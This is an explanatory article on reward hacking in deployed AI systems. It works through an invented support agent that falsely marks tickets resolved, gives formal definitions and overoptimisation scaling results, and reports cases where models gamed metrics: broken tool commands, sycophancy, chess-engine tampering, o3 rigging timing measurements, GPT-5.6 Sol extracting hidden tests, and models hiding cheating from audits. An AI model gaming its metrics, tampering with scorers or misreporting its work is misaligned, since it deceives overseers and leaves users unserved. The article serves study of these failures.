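# Detecting runaway exploitation of an output-based reward metric in deployed AI systems

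## Output-based rewards and how deployed systems optimise them

Many deployed AI systems are optimised for a metric based on their outputs. Developers train chatbots on users' approval ratings, and companies judge coding assistants by how many tests their code passes. These metrics are easy to collect, and a system that scores higher often does better work. But a system can also raise its score in ways that don't help the people who chose the metric. Researchers call this reward hacking, or exploitation of the metric. It becomes runaway exploitation when it keeps growing because nothing in the system stops it.

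In an invented example, a customer-support agent built on a language model handles 1,000 tickets a day. Its operator scores it on the number of tickets it marks "resolved". That count is the reward metric, the number that people train, select or instruct a system to raise. It only approximates the operator's true objective, which is to have customers' problems solved. The metric is output-based because it depends on what the system produces or brings about (here, a status field in a database), not on how the system worked. The agent can therefore score on any ticket either by solving the problem and marking the ticket or by just marking it.

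The agent will not treat every ticket alike, because a language model draws each reply from a probability distribution over possible replies, called its policy. For a refund request, the policy might give 80% probability to issuing the refund, 15% to passing the customer to a person and 5% to closing the ticket without doing anything. Optimising the agent shifts these probabilities.

The usual tool for shifting them is reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the procedure in plain terms: developers give the model a prompt, rate the responses it writes, and update the model so that higher-rated responses become more likely. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's account of how it trained a reasoning model, supplies the arithmetic. For each question the model writes 16 answers. A program checks the final result of each one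 and assigns a reward r, and the training algorithm then computes an "advantage" for answer i:

A_i = (r_i − mean of the 16 rewards) / (standard deviation of the 16 rewards)

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right, and ignore a second reward that DeepSeek gave for correct formatting. With r = 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58, so the update makes right answers more probable and wrong ones less probable. Over 10,400 such steps, the model's accuracy on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The formula contains no term for the reasoning between question and answer. If the support agent's operator trained it this way, a ticket closed without any work would get the same reward, r = 1, as a solved ticket.

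Optimisation pressure is how strongly training, selection or search pushes a system towards high scores. More training steps increase it, and a penalty for moving away from the starting policy reduces it. Developers commonly measure that movement by the KL divergence, which is zero when two policies are identical and is expressed in nats (the unit of information based on natural logarithms). DeepSeek applied such a penalty with a small weight, 0.001, and every 400 steps it replaced the policy used as the starting point with the latest one, so the model could end up far from its original policy.

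The general problem is known as Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in a 1975 work on British monetary policy that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once it is used for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the law its familiar wording in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." While nobody gains from falsely marking tickets resolved, the tickets marked resolved are mostly solved, and the count is a good guide. Rewarding the marks changes behaviour, and with it the correlation that made the count useful. Similarly, a car dealer who pays staff by the number of cars they sell may find them selling at a loss. The law doesn't quantify the damage, and under mild pressure a metric often remains a fair guide.

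The standard example in AI comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (December 2016). OpenAI had trained an agent on CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game that gives points for hitting targets along the course but not directly for progress around it. The researchers had assumed that the score would reflect the goal of finishing the race. Instead, the agent circled in a lagoon, knocking over the same three targets each time they reappeared, while its boat caught fire and hit other boats. Its average score was 20% higher than that of human players.

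### Scoring the output or scoring the process

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared training a model on its final answers with training it on the reasoning behind them, using grade-school mathematics. One model was trained only on whether its final number was right, and another was trained to imitate people's full written reasoning. They gave wrong final answers at similar rates, 23.5% for the output-trained model and 22.3% for the process-trained one. However, when human raters read the reasoning behind correct answers, they found at least one faulty step in 19.8% of the output-trained model's solutions, against 11.4% of the other's. One solution, for example, reached the correct number of face masks, 12, by claiming that "there are 2 days in a day". The raters disagreed a good deal, so the gap between the two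 models is rough.

Output scoring takes less human labour than process scoring. Uesato and colleagues needed one to four tokens of human-provided answer per problem for the output-trained model (a token is a word or a fragment of one), and hundreds for the model that imitated reasoning. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) used harder problems whose final answers a program could check without human labour, but scoring the steps required 800,000 human judgements on 75,000 solutions. Process scoring also requires someone who understands the work. Uesato and colleagues point out that a computer can measure the area and power consumption of a chip layout, but only an expert can say whether each design decision was sound. For the support agent, counting status fields takes no human time, while reading all 1,000 transcripts at five minutes each would take 83 hours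 a day.

*Beyond Pipelines* (2025), a survey of AI agents, describes output-based reward as one of the mainstream approaches in mathematics and coding, and lists low cost among its main advantages. The drawback, according to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), is that such rewards are sparse and do not indicate which step caused a success or failure.

People cannot label every step indefinitely, so developers who use process scoring train a second model to do it. *VeriGate* (2026), a paper on combining process and output scores, warns that these learned scorers can be biased, miscalibrated and open to reward hacking. DeepSeek kept learned scorers of either kind out of its reasoning training for that reason. The reliability of an output-based reward then depends heavily on who or what verifies the output. Developers can check a mathematical answer against a reference, but the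 support agent writes its own "resolved" flag. Uesato and colleagues recommend output-based feedback where a reliable and complete measure exists, and process-based feedback otherwise. They add that mathematics makes output-based feedback look better than it might elsewhere, because a wrong step usually leads to a wrong answer. In a product that people use, by contrast, manipulating them may raise the satisfaction they report.

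### Four routes of optimisation in use

Releasing a system does not end the pressure on it. It can continue by four routes, and one product may combine several of them.

The most direct way for a deployed system to optimise a reward is to learn from live feedback. Cursor, a code editor company, updates its coding model Composer based on users' reactions. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, a post by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues that a Daily Dose of DS course dates to March 2026, describes the process. Cursor collects billions of tokens of user interactions and converts them into rewards based, for instance, on whether a user keeps an edit or sends a dissatisfied follow-up. It then adjusts the model, tests it and releases it. The whole process takes about five hours. In a comparison on live users, the model's edits survived in the codebase 2.28% more often and dissatisfied follow-ups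 fell by 3.13%.

The same loop also rewarded two tricks. Cursor had been discarding examples in which the model issued an invalid command to one of its tools, so the model learned to issue broken commands on tasks it would probably fail, which spared it a negative reward. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it could not lose points for code it had not written. The rate of edits fell until Cursor noticed the change through its monitoring and altered the reward. Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to sustain with live users than in a simulated test, because people with work to finish will object. That is plausible for broken commands but less so for cheats that please the user, and they themselves say the argument holds only if the reward truly captures what users want.

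Retraining on production data works more slowly. Developers gather records from the running product and use them to train a later version. *Agent-in-the-Loop* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes how Airbnb fed the choices of human support staff, including whether they adopted a draft and why, back into the model that drafts their replies. This cut the retraining cycle from months to weeks. Intercom's support agent Fin also runs on models trained on past customer conversations. VentureBeat reports that Fin resolves 2 million queries a week and that Intercom went further by applying reinforcement learning to real resolution outcomes.

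In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT with, among other changes, a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and fuelled their anger, and OpenAI began to withdraw it within days. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting this behaviour. The update had looked good in trials with a small number of users before release, but those trials relied on thumbs-up rates, stated preferences and usage patterns. Thumbs-up rates were a poor test because training had just made the model better at getting them.

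A system can also optimise a reward without any change to the model. In best-of-N selection, the system generates N candidate outputs, a scorer ranks them, and the user sees only the top-ranked one. Uesato and colleagues cut the share of wrong final answers from 41.1% to 14.1% by sampling 96 solutions per problem and choosing among them with a learned scorer. Lightman and colleagues found that their scorer trained on individual steps outperformed one trained on outputs by a wider margin as N grew, so the scorer's quality matters more when there are more candidates.

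The same search will also select replies that the scorer wrongly rates highly. Suppose that 2% of the support agent's draft replies falsely tell the customer that the problem is fixed, and that the scorer rates these replies highest. With a single draft, 2% of customers receive one. The chance that at least one of N drafts makes this false claim is 1 − 0.98^N, so the same policy sends it to 28% of customers with 16 drafts and 86% with 96.

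Finally, the operator can write the target into the agent's instructions. If the support agent is told to keep the resolution rate above 90% and can read its own dashboard, it can adjust its behaviour from ticket to ticket without being trained on that number. In 2025, Palisade Research asked reasoning models to win at chess against a stronger opponent, and some of them tried to delete or alter the opposing program. In an opinion article, *Narrow Metrics Teach AI Agents to Cheat, Hack, and Flatter*, the economist Acemoglu (2026) gives a similar account of the breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. They kept pursuing the goal they had been given, and justified this in their reasoning log with "task impossible, peers doing it". Acemoglu mainly blames training on narrow metrics. Models that pursue written targets have usually been through such training, so it is hard to say how much of their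 behaviour comes from the instruction.

### Checking the support agent

To tell solved tickets from those merely marked as solved, the operator needs a held-out measure, a more expensive check of the true objective that nobody uses to train, select or instruct the system. Fin, a customer support agent, counts a conversation as an "assumed resolution" if the customer stays silent for 24 hours after its last reply, and charges $0.99 per resolution. The customer may be silent because the problem is solved or because they have given up. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026), which describes the training of another support agent, measures the share of conversations closed without a human operator but tracks repeat contact separately, because a closed conversation may not be a resolved one. Human assessors also review conversations, and the stated goal is to keep critical errors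 below 5% of what they review.

The invented agent has two checks of this kind: the share of resolved tickets that customers reopen, and a daily audit in which staff read 50 randomly chosen resolved tickets. Suppose customers reopen 5% of the tickets the agent solved and 40% of those it only marked as resolved, and compare two days.

| | Day A | Day B |
|---|---|---|
| Solved and marked | 700 | 600 |
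| Merely marked | 100 | 350 |
| Passed to a person | 200 | 50 |
| Reward metric (tickets marked resolved) | 800 | 950 |
| Share reopened | 9.4% | 17.9% |
| Unsolved tickets expected in an audit of 50 | about 6 | about 18 |

The reward metric rises by 19% from day A to day B while the number of solved tickets falls by 14%. An operator who watches only the score sees a better agent, but reopenings and the audit both indicate a worse one. Reopenings arrive late, and on these numbers 60% of the customers whose tickets the agent only marked as solved never come back. The audit takes someone about four hours a day. Subtracting reopened tickets from the score, much as Fin cancels the charge when a customer returns to the same conversation, would make the score more accurate. However, reopenings would then be part of the reward metric, so the agent could gain by making tickets harder to reopen, and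 only the audit would still be held out.

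## What counts as exploiting a metric

Between day A and day B, the support agent's count of resolved tickets rose while the number it actually solved fell. Most people would call that exploitation. Researchers have proposed two formal definitions that agree on this case but differ on less obvious ones.

### Two formal definitions

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask whether any change of policy could raise the metric while making the true outcome worse. Write M(π) for the average score that a policy π gets on the metric, and T(π) for its average "true reward", an ideal number that captures the true objective exactly. The metric is hackable if there are two policies π and π′ such that

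M(π′) > M(π) and T(π′) < T(π)

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, which all matter equally to the owner. If the owner rewards it for the attic and the bedroom, the metric is unhackable, because no choice of rooms scores higher than another while leaving fewer rooms clean. A metric that rewards only the attic is hackable, because cleaning just the attic scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms. The support agent's metric is also hackable, because M rises from 800 to 950 between day A and day B while T falls from 700 to 600.

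Almost every metric fails this test. Skalse and colleagues prove that when a system can mix its actions in any proportion, a metric is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if either the metric or the true reward is constant. Suppose the support agent had to treat all 1,000 tickets alike. It could solve them all (a score of 1,000, with 1,000 solved), falsely mark them all (a score of 1,000, with none solved) or pass them all to a person (a score of 0, with none solved). No switch between these policies raises the score and lowers the number solved, so the metric would be unhackable. Once the agent can mix them, it can raise its score by solving 100 fewer tickets and falsely marking 250, as it did on day B.

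The restricted case also shows a gap in the definition. Falsely marking every ticket as solved earns the top score there, but the metric still counts as unhackable because solving every ticket earns the same score, and the definition does not treat a tie between the best and worst policies as a violation.

In other respects the definition is arguably too strict, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge. Losing one solved ticket counts as much as losing 700. The definition also covers pairs of policies that training would hardly ever reach, such as a pair in which one policy scores low but does enormous good. They note that an agent is very unlikely to solve climate change while learning to wash dishes. Calling a metric hackable therefore means that a system could exploit it, and most systems trained on hackable metrics may never do so to any serious extent.

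Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, start from how people choose metrics. A designer usually has ordinary behaviour in mind and picks a number that tracks the goal under that behaviour. Their definition therefore needs a reference policy, such as the system before optimisation or a typical human worker. The metric must correlate positively with the true reward across the situations and actions that the reference policy produces. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the metric earns less true reward than the reference policy:

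T(optimised policy) < T(reference policy)

Take day A as the reference, and give each ticket a 1 or 0 for being marked resolved and another for being solved. The correlation is

r = (0.70 − 0.80 × 0.70) / √(0.80 × 0.20 × 0.70 × 0.30) = 0.76

so the resolved count was a reasonable metric. On day B the correlation drops to 0.28 and the agent solves fewer tickets, which makes this reward hacking.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the definition in five simulated settings. In one, a few self-driving cars shared a road with human drivers and earned reward for the average speed of traffic, while the true objective was a short total commute. Under ordinary driving, faster traffic was associated with shorter commutes. When trained to maximise average speed, the self-driving cars blocked the on-ramps, so highway traffic flowed freely while cars on the ramps waited indefinitely. The true reward fell from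 −2,280 to −57,380. In all five settings, the metric correlated with the true reward under the reference policy, but optimising the metric pushed the true reward below the reference level.

Requiring a correlation excludes metrics that were never sensible. If an operator rewarded the agent for leaving customers angry, the choice of metric would be to blame for the bad result. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) calls this definition less strict than Skalse and colleagues' definition, and it is also easier to satisfy in practice. A developer who can prove that the optimised system does at least as well as the reference has ruled out reward hacking under this definition.

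However, the verdict depends heavily on the reference policy. Suppose that on day C the agent solves 750 tickets, falsely marks 200 as solved and passes on 50. There are twice as many false closures as on day A, but the agent solves more tickets than the reference policy's 700, so the day does not count as reward hacking. It would count if the reference were a human team that solves 800.

The correlation also gives no information about actions that the reference policy never takes. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) shows mathematically that the correlation requirement does not constrain how the proxy and true rewards relate for such actions. If the support agent gains write access to the ticket database and closes every ticket with one command, the 0.76 measured on day A does not apply to that command. Laidlaw and colleagues regard this lack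 of constraint as an advantage, because realistic exploits often involve behaviour that was rare or absent before optimisation. A high correlation on past data is therefore weak reassurance for an operator whose agent has just acquired new tools.

### Sorting individual cases

Both definitions compare averages over whole policies, but an operator who finds one suspicious ticket has to decide what kind of event it was. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) describes reward hacking as pursuing an "unexpected and undesirable strategy" that scores highly, and several other kinds of event can look the same to an observer.

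An honest error can look like exploitation. The agent may request a refund, fail to notice that the payment tool has crashed, and mark the ticket resolved. The metric goes up and the customer gets nothing, just as with a deliberate false closure. A single ticket may not show which of the two happened, but a pattern across tickets can. An agent that only makes mistakes should also leave some solved tickets open, whereas an agent that exploits the metric tends to err in the direction that raises it. The broken commands that Cursor's coding model issued would have looked like mistakes if they had not come on tasks the model would probably fail.

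Training can turn an error into exploitation without the system intending it, because it reinforces closing a ticket by mistake as strongly as solving it. *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs*, a 2025 forum post, argues that older systems mostly stumbled on their exploits this way. But recent reasoning models often reason about how people will evaluate them and cheat on purpose.

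An unexpected solution can also be legitimate. Suppose the agent notices that 60 tickets come from one faulty invoice template, gets the template corrected and closes all 60 with the same message. Nobody planned for this and the score jumps, but the customers' problems are solved. Whether a solution is legitimate often depends on the rules of the task. Security contests, for example, explicitly allow methods of breaking into a system that would be unacceptable in ordinary work. Where the instructions are vague, reasonable reviewers may classify the same run differently.

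Tampering with the scorer is one kind of exploitation. Skalse and colleagues treat it as a special case of reward hacking, in which the agent corrupts the process that generates the reward, for instance a sensor or the memory that stores the score. The support agent tampers if it rewrites the script that counts marked tickets, whereas falsely marking a ticket only gives that script a false input. Skalse and colleagues consider the boundary between tampering and other reward hacking somewhat imprecise, but it matters to the operator because false marks can't push the count above the number of tickets, while a rewritten script can output any number.

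A single run can include a failed attempt, a successful exploit and tampering, in that order, as one by OpenAI's reasoning model o3 did. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, asked o3 to write a fast program for a graphics processor and scored it on running time. The model had its program copy the reference solution's output instead of computing its own, and labeled this a "cheating route" in a code comment. That version crashed because of a bug, but the model fixed the bug and the next version worked. Later it altered the time measurements, which let it record any duration.

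Attempts to exploit a metric need to be counted separately from successes. METR found attempts at reward hacking in 1% to 2% of o3's runs on two sets of tasks. That figure counts attempts, so it would include a run whose only exploit crashed. A failed attempt doesn't raise the score, so the operator can find it only in a record of the agent's work. A monitor trained on attempts measures something different from a fall in solved tickets. Suppose the support agent tries to close 300 unsolved tickets and a database rule blocks 280 of those attempts. The metric is inflated by only 20 tickets, but it may be inflated by 300 the next day if someone relaxes the rule.

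Some rewarded habits do no harm. *Confusion around the term reward hacking*, a forum post from March 2026, gives the example of a scorer that happens to favour the word "genuinely". A model trained against it will use the word more than its developers wanted. Technically the model is exploiting a flaw in its reward, but the post considers such cases unconcerning. Under the definition by Laidlaw and colleagues, this behaviour would be reward hacking only if the true reward fell below the reference level.

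The post distinguishes two phenomena that people call "reward hacking". In the first, training reinforces unwanted behaviour because the reward was faulty. In the second, which the post calls task gaming, a model cheats on a task described in its instructions. Flattery learned from users' ratings is an example of the first and need not involve any task to cheat on. Task gaming can arise even when the outcome labels used in training are perfect. The post speculates that it may also come from well-specified training that taught a model persistence. A run in which a model cheats therefore does not prove that its training reward was faulty.

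### Shaped by reward or pursuing it

A support agent that falsely closes tickets may have learned the habit in training, or it may be working out what raises its score and doing that. The dashboard looks the same in both cases as long as false closures raise the score.

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that reward builds habits. In common training methods, reward strengthens whatever computation led to the rewarded action. An agent rewarded for putting rubbish in a bin is processing information about rubbish and bins at the time, so training strengthens its tendency to recognise rubbish and put it away. Turner asks why the agent should come to care about the reward any more than about the colour of the training room's walls, which accompanied the reward just as reliably. He also argues that selecting for high reward need not produce a system that seeks reward,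 just as evolution selected people for passing on their genes without producing people who aim to maximise that. He would call a system a "reward optimizer" if it reliably chose getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward.

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano objected in the comments on Turner's essay. He argued that if a system understands the world well, choosing actions it expects to be rewarded will tend to outscore trying to complete the task, so training should come to favour the reward-seeking policy. Lukas Finnveden added that this is more likely when reward and task constantly differ slightly. For example, a model trained on human ratings may almost always score a little higher by considering what will please the rater. Steve Byrnes replied that a slightly higher reward does not guarantee that training will favour a policy, because other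 features of the training algorithm can favour a different one. According to *When is reward ever the optimization target*, the writer gwern holds that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms.

Whether a system learns to seek reward depends largely on what it can already think about when reinforcement learning begins. Turner's rubbish-collecting agent has no concept of reward early on, so training has no thoughts about reward to strengthen. A language model has already been trained on text about graders and test suites. That case is the relevant one for most deployed agents, but Turner wrote that he had not yet analysed it. His argument still shows that training on reward doesn't automatically produce reward-seeking, but it gives less reason to expect that language models will avoid it.

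The two descriptions lead to different predictions once the reward is gone. Suppose the operator stops counting resolved tickets and tells the agent so, but does not retrain it. An agent with a habit should go on falsely closing about 350 tickets a day, as on day B, because nothing has weakened the habit. An agent that pursues the score should stop, then start exploiting any replacement metric once it learns what that is. If the operator drops the count without telling the agent, neither agent's behavior should change, because the one pursuing the score would still believe that resolved tickets are rewarded.

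Cheating on an outside evaluation is hard to interpret for the same reason. METR notes that models receive no reward for their scores on its tests, and it treats cheating on them as evidence of behaviour learned in training. *Confusion around the term reward hacking* accepts this as one of several plausible causes. A model that pursues reward would also cheat if it mistook the test for training.

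A model that tries to please the grader and a model that pursues the intended objective behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour, as the safety organisation Apollo Research explains. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes them by training a model further on synthetic documents that change what it believes the grader rewards, so that pleasing the grader and pursuing the intended objective require different actions. Bronson Schoen, who advised on the project, cites it as evidence that models adapt to what they think the grader rewards. According to the podcast MLST, which interviewed three of the researchers, the o3 results come from a version partway through training, before any safety training. They are therefore weaker evidence about a released product.

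Schoen was replying to nostalgebraist (2026), who accepts in *Models may behave differently in graded episodes* that models adapt to graders but doubts that this explains their faults in everyday use. He distinguishes "reward-instilled reflexes" from "flexible reward-pursuit". For example, Anthropic's Claude Opus tends to make its work look more successful than it is. In his experience, the model readily recognizes that the user dislikes this but does it anyway, as one would expect from a habit but not from an attempt to please. Schoen counters that many users see models exploit tests in ordinary coding, and that nostalgebraist gives his own experience too much weight. The two positions are partly compatible, since the same model could pursue a score when it expects grading and act out of habit otherwise.

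How far the support agent's operator can trust an audit depends on whether the agent exploits the metric out of habit or pursues the score. If it's a habit, 50 randomly chosen tickets give a fair picture of the other 950. If the agent pursues the score and can tell which tickets staff will read, those 50 will look better than the rest.

### METR's three readings of GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR's (2026) estimate of the "50% time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol varied by a factor of more than 20 depending on how it classified cheating. To measure this horizon, METR gives a model software tasks, estimates how long each would take a person, and calculates the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. A horizon of 10 hours means the model completes about half of the tasks that take a person 10 hours. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring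 Rules* (2026) points out that it does not mean the model runs for 10 hours.

METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses methods that the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected rate of any public model that METR had tested with the same basic agent software. In one task it hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the secret tests, and in another it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

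| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The rule for counting cheating can change the result. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at tasks that take a person 20 hours. It solves three honestly, fails three honestly and passes four by cheating. Its success rate is 30% if the four cheating attempts count as failures, 50% if they are discarded (three out of six) and 70% if they count as successes. These rates put its time horizon below, at and above 20 hours, respectively.

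None of the three treatments isolates what the model can do. Counting cheating as failure may understate ability, because the model gets no credit for tasks it could have solved honestly but didn't. It can also overstate ability, because cheating that METR missed still counts as success. Counting detected cheating as success measures how often the model can get a passing score by any means. Discarding those attempts would be fair if cheating were spread evenly, but it left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks. The higher estimates also lie far outside the range of the test. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the tasks take people between a few minutes and a day.

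METR does not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, though METR reports that it changed no conclusions as a result. The spread between the numbers shows that the cheating occurred on tasks where reclassifying a few runs changes the estimate substantially. It does not measure how often the model cheats, which METR notes can depend on the wording of prompts and instructions.

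METR was somewhat reassured by how open the misbehaviour was, because this suggests that OpenAI would also notice worse tendencies. METR would be more worried by a future model that showed much less misbehaviour, since training might have taught that model to avoid detection. The three readings would move closer together whether the model had stopped cheating or learned to hide it.

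## How much can be lost: bounded and unbounded errors in a metric

How much an operator loses to exploitation depends on how far the metric can drift from the true objective. If the gap between them is bounded for everything the system might do, the loss is bounded too.

### A limit on the loss

Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, define the "proxy gap" as an output's true reward minus its score on the metric. As before, let M(π) be a policy's average score on the metric and T(π) its average true reward, measured in the same units. Suppose that the two differ by at most e for every policy the system can reach:

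|M(π) − T(π)| ≤ e

Call the policy with the highest metric π_M and the policy with the highest true reward π_T. Then

T(π_M) ≥ M(π_M) − e ≥ M(π_T) − e ≥ T(π_T) − 2e

The outer steps use the limit on the gap, and the middle step holds because no policy scores higher than π_M. Maximising the metric therefore loses at most 2e of true reward compared with the best available policy. With e = 50, a policy that solves 500 tickets and one that solves 400 could both score 450, and the system might settle on the worse one, losing the full 100. If the metric can only overstate true reward, as the support agent's count does when the agent marks every ticket it solves, the last step loses nothing and the limit falls to e.

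By the same reasoning, an operator who sees the metric rise by more than 2e can conclude that the true outcome improved, whatever the system did to raise the metric.

The limit on the loss holds only if e covers the error under every policy the system can reach. On day A, the support agent's count overstated the solved tickets by 100, and an operator might have set e to 100. On day B, the overstatement was 350. A policy that falsely marks every ticket as solved overstates the count by 1,000, and since there are only 1,000 tickets, a limit of 1,000 on the loss rules nothing out. The value of e depends on the worst policy the system can reach, which records of ordinary operation don't show.

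### Attributes that the metric leaves out

A metric can be perfectly accurate about what it measures and still leave out something that matters. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies a world with several attributes that people value, all drawing on a limited resource. The system's reward includes only some of these attributes.

Their example is a content recommendation service whose designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True reward is the sum of the four. Users' attention and screen space are limited, so the squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement and diversity are costly to measure, and well-being is extremely hard to measure. The designers reward only revenue and engagement.

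Suppose that the service starts with a simple chronological feed, which is good for diversity and well-being but earns little, and that no attribute can fall below zero:

| | Start | Partway | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising revenue | 1 | 5 | 7.07 |
| Engagement quality | 1 | 5 | 7.07 |
| Content diversity | 7 | 5 | 0 |
| Community well-being | 7 | 5 | 0 |
| Reward metric (first two rows) | 2 | 10 | 14.1 |
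| True reward (all four rows) | 16 | 20 | 14.1 |

Optimisation helps at first, because the feed neglected revenue and engagement. An even split gives the highest possible true reward, 20. But the system doesn't stop there, because it can still raise its score by taking resources from the other two attributes, which the metric omits. The true reward ends up lower than it started. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that whenever optimisation settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum. Otherwise, the system could lower one further and move the freed resources to a rewarded attribute.

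In this example the floor at zero limits the damage to 5.9 below the best state. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that there is no such limit if an omitted attribute can fall far enough and if pushing the world a long way in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad. The second condition typically holds when each extra unit of an attribute is worth less than the last, or takes more resources to produce. Suppose that attribute x can rise only by as much as attribute y falls, and that each contributes 1 − e^(−level) to true reward (e is the base of natural logarithms). At x = y = 0 the true reward is 0. If the system is rewarded for x alone, the benefit from x never exceeds 1 but the harm from y keeps growing, so the true reward is −146 when x reaches 5 and about −22,000 when x reaches 10.

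The early gain is real, so the problem is easy to miss in a short trial. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, near the starting state, rewarding the attributes people currently care about most raises true reward, provided the system doesn't waste resources.

The support agent's metric also omits the money the agent pays out in refunds. Its count cannot exceed 1,000 a day, but that does not limit the loss, because an agent could satisfy every customer with a large enough refund and run up a ruinous bill while the count stayed correct.

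Adding the missing attributes may not be enough. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) extends the model to a system whose metric depends on all the same attributes people care about, and gives conditions under which some metrics still lead to catastrophe. In one simple example, the metric's highest-scoring state is the one people value least. Weak optimisation shifts probability among the states, but strong optimisation puts nearly all of it on that worst state. The example shows that such metrics can exist, but it doesn't show that designers are likely to choose one.

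*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) shows that, in its model, an agent that optimises a misspecified objective over a very large set of outcomes does catastrophically badly with high probability. The mathematics centres on how much information the metric carries about the true objective. How far the result applies to a product depends on whether the system can choose among that many outcomes. A support agent that can only press three buttons does not have that many to choose from, but one that can write and run code might.

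### Overoptimisation of a learned metric

Many metrics come from a reward model, a model trained to predict which of two responses people would prefer. It is most reliable on responses like those it was trained on, and optimisation moves the system's outputs away from those. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measures the effects of this shift.

Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters, because collecting enough human ratings would have been too expensive, and treated its score as the true reward. They used its labels to train smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, and then optimised a language model against these using both best-of-n selection and reinforcement learning. With both methods, the true reward rose at first and then fell, while the smaller model's score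 kept rising.

They described the curves using d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy:

best-of-n: true reward = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: true reward = d(a − b·log d)

The starting policy has a true reward of zero. In the best-of-n formula, a is the rate of improvement at the start and b is how quickly that improvement erodes. The KL divergence of best-of-n depends only on the number of candidates: log n − (n − 1)/n. With a = 1 and b = 0.25, the formula gives:

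| Candidates (n) | KL divergence (nats) | d | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 16 | 1.8 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.4 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.2 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 16.0 | 4.0 | 0 |

The peak is at d = a/(2b) and is quite flat. An operator who stops anywhere between 16 and 1,000 candidates loses at most a tenth of the possible gain. Losing all of it takes 24 million candidates per reply, which would be too expensive to generate. The last row is also an extrapolation. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to n = 1,000 and tested it successfully at n = 60,000, but did not test larger values.

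With the same a and b, the reinforcement-learning formula peaks at d = 20, or about 400 nats, which is 100 times the KL divergence at the best-of-n peak. This ratio doesn't measure relative safety, because the fitted coefficients differ between the two methods and KL divergence grows much faster in reinforcement learning. Each training step starts from the policy produced by the previous step, whereas best-of-n always searches near the starting policy. When Gao and colleagues compared the methods at equal scores on the metric instead of equal KL divergence, the two looked more alike. The reinforcement-learning formula also has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it probably fails for very small changes.

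In these experiments the gap between metric and true reward grew with d. A value of e measured after light optimisation therefore doesn't hold after heavy optimisation. Larger reward models had a smaller b, so the true reward eroded more slowly. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Making the optimised language model five times larger hardly changed where the true reward peaked, though Gao and colleagues tried only two sizes.

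The setup leaves out any difference between what human raters reward and what they want, because the 6-billion-parameter model's scores were treated as correct by definition. The language models were also too weak to manipulate their scorer deliberately. Gao and colleagues warn that the curves may no longer hold once models can do so, and such changes can be abrupt.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found a similar decline in methods that train a language model directly on preference data, without a separate reward model. The reinforcement-learning formula fitted the results well, with GPT-4's judgements used as the true reward. A simple quadratic in d fitted about equally well, so the evidence is stronger for a rise and fall than for this exact formula.

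### How much data the metric needs

Gao and colleagues could not find a clean rule for how the curves depend on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. If people have made M comparisons between responses and the policy may move K nats from its starting point, the largest achievable gain grows roughly as

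√min(log M, K)

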